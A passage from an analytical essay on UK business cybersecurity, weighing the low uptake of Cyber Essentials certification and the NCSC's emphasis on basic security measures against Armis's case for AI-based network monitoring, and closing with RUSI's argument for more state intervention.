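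Few businesses take part in Cyber Essentials. Certificates last 12 months, according to the official statistics, *Cyber Essentials management information*. CyberSmart, a company that sells certification, uses those statistics to put the total for the year to June 2026 at 46,245 certificates. The skills study implies that Britain has about 1.4 million businesses with employees, so at most about 3% hold a certificate, and fewer if some certificates belong to charities and public bodies. With so few businesses certified, even a very effective scheme can't do much for the country.

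Armis's warning about audits applies to Cyber Essentials too. A company can pass the standard level based on its own answers and then feel safer than it is. The Plus audit partly guards against this, but it checks only five controls, and only on the day of the visit.

In *Why ‘building strong foundations’ has never mattered more* (2026), the NCSC calls basic security measures the best way to repel "many of the commodity attacks" it sees, meaning attacks with widely available tools. These measures also help against states, because state hackers often use flaws that already have a fix. But they didn't keep the newest models out of Zero Energy. Nobody was monitoring that network, so the result supports adding detection to good basic practice, but it doesn't establish that the detection has to come from an AI product.

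Armis and the NCSC agree on much of this. Armis calls multi-factor authentication and password rules necessary, though no longer sufficient on their own. It also gives the conventional advice to keep backups that nobody can alter and divide networks into zones, and it says security teams underrate patching. Like the NCSC, it wants companies to invest before an attack. They differ mainly on what a company with limited money should buy first. On the present evidence, a firm that can't install updates promptly or doesn't know what is on its network would gain more from fixing those problems than from AI-based monitoring, though an AI tool may help it find out what is on its network. A firm that already does both well has a better case for AI-based monitoring, provided it has somebody to run it.

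Neither approach deals with companies that choose to do very little. In Computer Weekly's *UK government must get its hands dirty on security, report says* (2026), RUSI researchers Jamie MacColl and Joseph Jarnecki argue that the state should intervene more, treating resilience as a core part of Britain's economic security instead of leaving it to companies as an optional technical matter. One reason for the state to step in is that a company doesn't bear the whole cost of its own weak security. When Jaguar Land Rover's factories stopped, its suppliers lost money too, and spending more on their own defences would not have kept the orders coming.
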